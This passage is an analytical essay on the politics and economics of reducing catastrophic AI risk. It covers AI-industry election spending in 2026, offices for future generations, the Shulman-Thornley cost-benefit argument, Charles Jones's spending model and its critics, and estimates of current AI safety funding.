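Well-funded lobbying does not always succeed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, although much of the industry supported the measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, talked about protecting children and musicians. Both groups were already complaining about AI, and a senator could name them in a speech.

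The industry then turned to elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, has links to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, favours more regulation.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the two networks' spending for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his figures, they spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety bill. He lost a primary for Congress in June. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI law may bring millions of dollars in attack advertising, although some of the $21.3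 million supported him. Bores thought the spending had raised the profile of the issue.

The general election in November went badly for many of the candidates these groups supported. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, followed the money race by race:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
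| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 against her later, from a group that wants stricter AI rules | Buckhout lost |
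| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But most of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side came from crypto, including more than $64 million in Ohio. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Public First has an interest in describing the election that way, though, and it lost in Alabama.

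The results are weak evidence about AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the defeated candidates in the table were Republicans who might have lost anyway. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so the groups had hardly tested their influence there. Legislators can probably learn more about the danger of offending the industry from the primaries, where fewer people vote and one group can dominate the advertising.

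*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centres helped to shape key races. A data centre is a large, visible building, and its neighbours know whom to blame for approving it. Their opposition fits the research on disasters, which finds that voters react to what affects them directly. But a politician can win these voters' support by opposing a data centre without doing anything about the risk that the models inside it cause a catastrophe.

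### Offices and declarations for future generations

Several governments have tried to make policymakers plan further ahead by appointing someone to represent future generations. Wales went furthest in law with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long term and to avoid "compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". A commissioner advises these bodies and can formally review their conduct, as in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026). A public body must publish its response to the commissioner's recommendations and follow them unless it has a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto its decisions. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure, and called the act's main duty vague and aspirational.

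In the best-known case, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a plan to build a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport, and the first minister rejected the plan in 2019. He cited its cost and its effect on the environment, so he might have done the same without her. The issue has since returned, and in Future Generations Wales' *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2026), her successor, Derek Walker, spoke out before a new announcement about the road.

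In November 2026, Walker also called for Wales to stop granting planning permission for new AI data centres until it has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). The Welsh government can refuse this request. Even if it agreed, companies could build elsewhere, so the effect on the risk of a worldwide catastrophe would be tiny.

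The Welsh office also works on a much shorter timescale than longtermists do. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), which has a chapter on AI, opens with a foreword in the voice of a ten-year-old girl in 2050, who thanks Wales for clean air. The foreword and the act's references to the needs of future generations are both based on the assumption that future people will be born, and neither offers much guidance on disasters that would cause human extinction.

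Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all elected politicians, respond to a report on the future that each government must produce, advise other committees and study new technologies. They rarely handle bills and have no power over the budget. The committee took up AI early, and at a hearing in 2021 its members questioned a program built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The committee has made AI more familiar to legislators, but it cannot require companies or ministries to act on the issue.

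Israel created a stronger office in 2001. Its commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in most areas, but not defence or foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare his opinion, which gave him some power to delay a bill when a committee was in a hurry. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the office, long before AI became a political issue.

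Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, intervene in court cases and call on people to stop damaging the environment. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged his office into the office of a general human rights ombudsman. A deputy still represents future generations, but has fewer independent powers and works mainly on the environment.

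These few cases suggest that an office survives more easily when it can only advise. A commissioner who delays politicians' bills gives them a reason to close the office. The comparison is rough, because Hungary's government was also weakening other independent bodies at the time.

The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in September 2024, created no office with powers of its own. Governments promised to take later generations into account and agreed to review their progress at a meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. If AI becomes dangerous in 2027, that review will come too late. A separate agreement adopted the same day, the Global Digital Compact, led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither can restrict what a company builds.

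### The democratic objection and the reply

Critics object that nobody elected these guardians and that the people they claim to represent cannot correct them or vote them out. For example, a commissioner might oppose a motorway on behalf of future generations, who might prefer the shorter journey. On this view, her publicly paid position gives her own political opinions more weight than anyone else's.

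Defenders of commissioners for future generations reply that elections already leave out people whom today's decisions will affect. A commissioner who can only ask questions and publish advice takes no decisions away from voters, and a parliament can abolish the office, as Israel's did. Democracies also give unelected judges and central bankers far more power than any of these commissioners has had.

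The reply works well for offices that advise, but less well for an office that can block a law, because a judge applies written rules while a guardian has to guess what people not yet born would want. Some guesses are much safer than others. People in 2100 may disagree about motorways, but hardly any of them would want to have inherited a ruined civilisation or a government they could never remove. A guardian therefore has a better claim to speak for them about irreversible catastrophes than about most of the subjects a commissioner usually deals with.

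A government could also try to reassure today's voters without appointing a guardian. It could set up a trust fund for AI safety research, the kind of fund that raised support in Jacobs and Matthews's experiments. The fund could publish its accounts and results each year, so that voters had something to see before the next election. Voters would still have to believe that the danger is real, and companies that oppose regulation could still spend money fighting it.

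## The argument that present lives alone justify large spending

Several writers have made the case for preventing catastrophes in terms officials already use. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports doing more about dangers such as asteroids and bioterrorism. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted all future human lives in estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact that would end humanity. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, surveyed the main threats and concluded that people could probably remove most of the risk by acting for the sake of the near future or by taking measures with other benefits, such as better public health.

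Posner divided society's yearly spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, to find the yearly probability at which the spending would match the expected loss. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) goes through his figures for asteroids. At the time, society spent about $4 million a year on the threat. An asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, at $2 million per life, would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion, so the spending would match the expected loss only if the yearly chance of such an impact was about 1 in 750 million. The estimated chance was 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that society should spend more.

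Parson agrees with the conclusion but objects that the method compares total spending with total risk, instead of measuring how much the next dollar would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would take decades of scientific progress to become a real threat.

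### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider three possible causes: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their argument runs:

1. The risk of a global catastrophe from these causes is about 1.85% over the next decade.
2. The US government could fund a package of measures against them for less than $400 billion over ten years.
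3. The package would lower the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. At the values US agencies already use, that cut is worth more to Americans alive today than the package costs.
5. Governments should fund measures that pass a cost-benefit test.
6. So the US government should fund the package, even if future generations count for nothing.

The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that would check wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They calculate its benefit as follows:

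1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. A cut of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, or 1 in 1,800.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
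4. Suppose the government pays the whole cost now and the whole benefit arrives in ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share is about $517 billion.

The package would cost each American about $1,200 over the decade and give each American now alive a benefit worth about $1,570. The value of a statistical life (VSL) works reasonably well for a personal risk as small as 1 in 1,800.

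The cautious version passes by less than a third. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, and they also give a result with the department's main VSL and a lower discount rate. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

| Assumption | Benefit to all Americans | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 0.1 points, VSL of $7 million, discount rate of 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
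| Cut of 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| VSL of $11.8 million | $5.5 trillion | 14 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

For Americans alive today, the last ratio is about 16. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the package works five times as well, which is the change with the least evidence. The higher VSL is easier to defend because the department now uses $14.2 million.

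The cautious result is weaker if analysts value years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 for each year in full health, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of a 0.1-point cut at $412 billion. About $330 billion of that goes to people already alive, which is less than $400 billion. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the whole package fails a cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation since the 1990s.

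### The borrowed risk estimates

The figure of 1.85% comes mostly from Toby Ord. He gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, 3% for engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over ten decades, this gives 1.85% for each.

These three estimates measure different kinds of event. Ord's 10% includes outcomes in which AI systems take permanent control but keep everyone alive. The pandemic figure would not include a plague that killed 5 billion people but left survivors who eventually rebuilt civilisation. Shulman and Thornley assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion, relying partly on the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after an American–Russian exchange would kill 5.5 billion in expectation.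 Shulman himself expects a less severe nuclear winter and a better emergency response, though he still expects billions of deaths.

Thornley has said online that they chose the threshold of 5 billion because the benefits exceed the costs at that level, and that he was less sure they would at 1 billion. At 1 billion, the calculation could assume only that a catastrophe kills one person in nine, so a 0.1-point cut would be worth about $129 billion. But a lower threshold would include more disasters, so the package might prevent more of them.

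The calculation of benefits uses only the size of the cut in risk, but the total risk affects how believable that cut is. To achieve the same cut, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk if the total is 1.85%, and more than half if the total is a tenth as high.

For AI alone, Ord's estimate implies a risk of about 1% per decade. If the risk builds up evenly between the dates covered, the expert panel's forecasts imply about 0.4% over the next ten years with slow AI progress and 2% with rapid progress. Ord's figure is therefore consistent with more recent opinion, although the panel was asked about a much smaller disaster, one that kills 10% of humanity.

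### The asserted effect

Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds. This illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than a chapter allows.

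On the cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by 0.077 percentage points to break even for Americans alive today. An official who thought the true effect was three-quarters of what Shulman and Thornley claim would have to reject it. With the VSL of $11.8 million and the 3% discount rate, a cut of about 0.03 percentage points would be enough.

Other researchers have also had to assume how much such spending would achieve. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, suppose that $250 billion would remove 20% of the risk from biological attacks and accidents that kill up to 100,000 people, but only 1% of the existential risk. They could still justify the spending under such a pessimistic assumption about existential risk because they counted the life-years of everyone who might live in the future. An analyst who counts only present lives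 would have to assume a much larger reduction in risk to justify the same spending.

### Taking the package apart

An official does not have to accept or reject the whole package. Shulman and Thornley add up its parts to $319.6 billion and then assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe. Nearly all the money goes on biology. The table shows how well each part would have to work to justify its own cost, if a 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion:

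| Part | Cost over ten years | Risk per decade, from Ord's figures | Cut needed to break even | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | About $300 billion | 0.30% | 0.046 points | 15% |
| Nuclear | Up to $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI | Up to $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

Spending $10 billion on AI research and governance breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or 1 in 52,000 for Americans alive today. It would have to remove only about a seven-hundredth of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate. Even if that risk were a hundred times lower than Ord thinks, removing 15% of it would be enough to break even. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the risk is minute or that the spending would barely reduce it.

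The second claim could be true, but researchers might fail to find methods that work on very capable systems, or companies might not use them. The required effect is also too small for any experiment to detect, which is the usual weakness of break-even analysis. Still, the benefit could be large enough that an official would want better evidence before refusing to fund the work.

The biological measures have to achieve much more to justify their cost, but they also have a second justification. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering this risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. This argument is based on past pandemics and doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented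 disaster, whereas the AI work has no such record to draw on.

Bundling the three parts therefore makes the AI proposal look more expensive, and perhaps better supported, than it is. Presenting them separately would let an official fund AI safety research without accepting a $122 billion wastewater monitoring network.

Valuing each part of the package separately and adding the results would slightly overstate the value of the whole, for the reason Martin and Pindyck give. The overstatement would be small because the package removes only a small part of the total risk.

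### Why the future-generations argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley object that the future-generations argument justifies far more than the modest programmes its supporters usually propose. A government that accepted the argument would have reason to pay for all of those programmes and also for measures with huge costs and tiny effects.

Under a cost-benefit test with the cautious assumptions, the government should spend at most about $6.5 billion to lower the risk of global catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley criticise longtermists, such as Matheny, who count all future lives but then compare the cost per life with a threshold meant for ordinary government programmes. If governments funded everything that looked cheap on this basis, they would spend more than most citizens would accept.

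In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) questions whether the value of the future is so large. His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth over the next billion years and inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. But this assumes that people today can change the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century would have to fall to about two in a million, whereas many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

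Suppose instead that the risk is 20% in every century, that 10 billion people are alive at any time, and that people today can affect only this century's risk. Lowering that risk by one percentage point then adds about 50 billion expected years of life, compared with about 3 billion if only people already alive are counted. Counting future generations would make the benefit roughly 15 times as large, which would justify a much bigger budget but not unlimited sacrifice.

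Whether the argument overshoots depends partly on how much danger remains after this century. If the danger soon falls to a very low level and stays there, as Ord expects, the totals are enormous again and the argument overshoots.

### Whether a cost-benefit policy would be nearly as safe

Shulman and Thornley believe that longtermists would lose little by accepting a policy limited to measures that pass a cost-benefit test. They expect that funding all such measures would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations.

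They give two reasons. The best ways to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and pandemic monitoring, are also cheap ways to save people now alive, so both policies would fund them. And once a government has paid for the best measures, the next ones achieve less. They illustrate this with made-up numbers for an engineered pathogen:

1. There is a 10% chance that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%.
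2. A monitoring network halves the second chance, so the total risk falls to 0.5%.
3. Paying biologists to do safer research halves the first chance. Alone, this would also have removed 0.5 points. After the network is in place, it removes only 0.25.

The arithmetic is right, but a longtermist could reasonably reply that 0.25 points is not small. If 50 quadrillion lives are at stake, it amounts to 125 trillion expected lives. The two policies may remove similar percentages of risk and still differ greatly in what a longtermist thinks matters. Shulman and Thornley also don't estimate the gap between the policies.

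Their second reason is that governments spend little now. They put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate Ord made in 2020. The less a government spends, the more likely the best measures are still unfunded. Both figures are old, and if spending on AI safety has grown much since, the next dollar will probably achieve less than they assume.

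### Ord's objections

Toby Ord commented online on an earlier version of the chapter. He was sympathetic to the idea that present lives justify substantial spending, but disputed the claim about overshooting and doubted that the sum was strong enough.

He argued that people can care deeply about humanity's survival without demanding extreme sacrifices for it. Most of us think people matter equally wherever they were born, but few of us conclude that a rich country must give away nearly everything it has. There can be limits on what morality requires of a person, and stricter limits on what a government may force people to give up for others. People may also care about extinction for reasons that have little to do with the number of future people, such as not wanting to be the last of thousands of generations. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world should spend at least 100 times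 as much on reducing existential risk as it did then, and perhaps 1% of its income in the longer term.

Thornley replied that they meant only the best-known version of the argument, which relies on an enormous number of good future lives. He accepted that other longtermist arguments do not lead to excessive spending, but said they give officials too little guidance. A budget office that believes extinction is especially bad still does not know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs.

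This seems right about the budget office. But a cost-benefit test gives a precise answer only after someone supplies the 0.1 points, while Ord's rule of thumb has the advantage of being openly imprecise. The two sides also differ on the amount. The package costs $40 billion a year, about 0.14% of US GDP, so a 1% target would be about seven times as high. That would be a large increase but hardly an extreme sacrifice.

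Ord also thought that the package would fail the test in smaller or poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of the American population and a lower VSL, so he estimated that its ratio of benefits to costs would be about 25 times worse. The cautious calculation uses a low American VSL, which makes the difference closer to 13 times (if the old British figure of £2 million is about $2.6 million). Britain would still get back only about an eighth of what the package cost. The AI work alone does much better, since Britain could pay the full $10 billion and break even if the work cut the risk by about 1 in 5,000.

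Ord pointed out that even in the United States, a package that only just passes on average probably contains parts that fail. Thornley answered that the average looked low because he and Shulman had made so many cautious assumptions at once, and that with more reasonable ones each part would plausibly pass. He then added the less cautious estimates to the chapter. He also suggested that countries could share the cost. The chapter gives the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every country would gain.

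Cost-benefit analysts usually distrust speculative estimates, but Thornley argued that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. This is not quite true when the package will probably do nothing but has a small chance of doing a great deal, because the average is then higher than the most likely result. However, cost-benefit analysis uses averages, so this correction does not change the calculation.

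Ord's most practical objection was that cost-benefit arguments influence civil servants who have to apply such tests, but have little effect on voters and elected politicians. Some people, he wrote, find such arguments boring or even repellent. Concern for future generations can move people more. Baum similarly thinks the far future can inspire people, both through analysis and through the emotional force of the idea that humanity's story might end.

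American budget rules strengthen this objection. Most of the package is public spending, and Congress can refuse to fund it whatever its ratio of benefits to costs. Thornley answered that cost-benefit analysis should decide which measures governments fund, and that advocates may use other arguments to win support for them. Ord replied that, in that case, he and Thornley disagreed little.

Ord and Thornley continued to disagree about democracy. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Ord preferred the word "infeasible", because voters elect leaders partly for their judgement, and we admire some leaders for moving ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery. Thornley replied that it would also be wrong to impose heavy burdens far beyond what citizens are willing to pay, though he did not think this applied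 to small, inefficient programmes.

### What the test leaves unfunded

A refuge for a small group of survivors is the clearest example of a measure that present lives alone don't justify. With a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe, a refuge that costs $1 billion, houses 1,000 people and lasts ten years would save at most about 18 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $130 million, far less than the refuge costs. A longtermist would add the value of everyone who might live because the residents survived, and could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

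An island country's preparations to close its borders and grow its own food might pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the country would be a refuge for everyone who lived there. For other refuges, Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend only what citizens are willing to pay for altruistic reasons, which could be a small amount. A refuge would probably help more against a pandemic or a nuclear winter than against hostile AI systems that could search for the survivors.

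A government that followed cost-benefit analysis would also divide its money differently from a longtermist one. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save people now alive, but a less efficient way to protect humanity's long-term future. With the same budget, a longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, and spend some of it on measures that fail the cost-benefit test.

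Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to accept these losses and not to lobby, even in private, for more spending than citizens would be willing to pay for. Otherwise people might refuse to work with longtermists, suspecting that they would impose heavy costs on everyone else if they gained power. This bargain is reasonable for a longtermist who expects the cost-benefit policy to remove most of the risk, but much less attractive to one who thinks that survival depends on measures that the cost-benefit test would reject.

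Baum lists giving up a dangerous technology among the large sacrifices that people may be able to justify only by appealing to the far future, because a society that abandoned AI would also lose its help in solving social problems. AI safety research costs little by comparison, so it is easy to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

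## A model of how much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package of measures is worth its cost, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much it would be best to spend in total. In his 2025 model, he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, and in the main version he gives no value to future generations.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, which Jones treats as a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a mortality risk over the next decade, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be worthwhile.

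Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them. The comparison also leaves out how effective the spending is, which matters more for AI. People in 2020 had good reason to think that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy from AI researchers. Jones therefore needs a model that includes effectiveness.

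### How the model works

In the model, one person represents the whole population. Over ten years, she divides her income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk from AI. She then faces a one-time risk of extinction, and if she survives, she lives out the rest of her life. Each extra dollar she spends on safety costs her a dollar of consumption and slightly lowers her chance of dying. She should keep spending on safety until the reduction in risk from the last dollar is worth one dollar to her.

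Jones turns this into a condition for the best share of income, s:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, V is about 180.

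For a rough answer, Jones picks values that he considers low:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An η of 0.01 seems modest, since multiplying the budget by 100 would then remove less than 5% of the risk. But it is a guess, and the model's answer is proportional to it.

The full model replaces this guess with a curve on which each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% with no spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones also reduces V to about 120, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and he discounts later benefits by 1% a year.

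| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
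| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend on AI risk is lower than in the baseline if spending is less effective, because safety is then poor value, and also if spending is much more effective, because a smaller budget is enough.

In the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which nearly doubles the budget. If he counted all 50 quadrillion people in the future-generations argument the same way, without discounting, the best budget would be about 99% of GDP.

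Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, and the other main assumptions from similarly wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is right.

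### When the best amount is zero

The person in the model should spend nothing if even the first dollar brings a benefit worth less than a dollar. Jones writes this condition approximately as:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The product ξTW is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If a year's GDP removed only a fifth as much risk, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%, which gives a product of 0.3. In the simulations, the best amount is zero mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

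But T, the length of the spending period, does not seem to belong in this condition. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs ten times as much as spending it for one year and buys about ten times as much safety, so T should cancel out. Jones appears to measure spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year. This makes a life look ten times too valuable compared with the cost of protecting it.

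GDP per person is about $86,000, so the baseline result of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $136,000 per person. This spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. On these assumptions, the spending costs about four times as much as it is worth.

With the same unit on both sides, the first dollar in the baseline brings a benefit of about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Any spending would be justified only if the initial risk were above about 2.4%. A risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%, the figure Jones reports for a risk of 1%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions did not concern a single decade. The expert panel's forecasts imply a risk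 of only 0.4% to 2% over the next ten years, and they are for a smaller disaster.

The result depends as much on the assumed curve relating spending to risk as on the correction, so the correction does not show that governments should spend nothing. In the baseline, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 900,000. Early research on a neglected problem could easily achieve more than that. If spending reduced risk ten times as effectively as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk would be about 2% of GDP a year.

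The rough formula also gives a positive answer after the same correction. V becomes 18 decades of consumption instead of 180 years, and the best share is 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones ended with a more cautious figure than his baseline, saying it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. The corrected rough formula gives that amount if the risk is a little under 2%.

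### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to the paper at a 2025 conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions nearly every part of its framework.

He thinks the risk from AI is more speculative than Covid-19 was. The pandemic clearly caused individual deaths, and the costs of fighting it were well defined. Climate change may be a closer parallel, but its dangers are also more concrete and predictable than those of AI. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, so under Jones's baseline it would spend at least 13 times as much on AI risk.

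Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind estimates of AI risk, because the answers may reflect overconfidence or how the questions were framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that one large survey focused on how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Jones can reply that his baseline risk of 1% is well below the survey medians and that his simulations include risks close to zero. That reply was good for the original results, but it is much weaker if the risk must exceed 2.4% before any spending is justified in the baseline case.

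*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a related objection, that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. But Jones's model only requires some chance of extinction, and a 1% chance is consistent with many misaligned systems being harmless.

A harder problem is that the model assumes safety spending reduces risk and changes nothing else. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how companies develop AI. If the best way to reduce the risk is to delay powerful systems, people would also have to wait longer for economic growth and medical advances. Jones weighed growth against extinction in a separate 2024 paper, but this model does not combine that decision with the decision about how much to spend on safety.

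The model also treats the probabilities as known. Some people prefer the option that does best under the worst plausible probabilities, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. This preference does not necessarily raise spending, even though the worst plausible risk is higher than the average one. If it is also plausible that the spending achieves nothing, the worst case is a high risk that money cannot reduce, and a person planning for that case would keep her money.

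Finally, the person in the model makes one decision for the whole decade and learns nothing during it. A real government could spend $10 billion, see whether researchers found methods that worked, and then expand the programme or close it. This makes a commitment to 15.8% of GDP less attractive and a small start more attractive than the model implies, because the first grants also help show whether later ones are worthwhile. Jones's paper does not answer the objections about ambiguity or learning, and Lashkari presents them as subjects for future work, not as reasons to drop the question.

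### Current spending on AI safety

Most of the publicly available figures come from charities. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grant-makers, lists amounts totaling about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Even so, Shulman and Thornley's figure of less than $100 million a year is badly out of date.

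Companies reveal less about their own spending. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not measure its total safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

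The company's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites its spending of $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and calculates that at least 73% of its compute spending did not serve paying customers. If all of that 73% were research and the 6% held throughout the year, safety would receive:

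$5.56 billion × 4 × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $1 billion a year

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, and the same share of that would be about $250 million. Neither estimate includes salaries.

Charities and Anthropic together may therefore spend around $3 billion in 2026, or about 0.01% of US GDP. Other companies and governments add to this, but even a total ten times as high would be only a tenth of the 1% of GDP that Jones defends. One percent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

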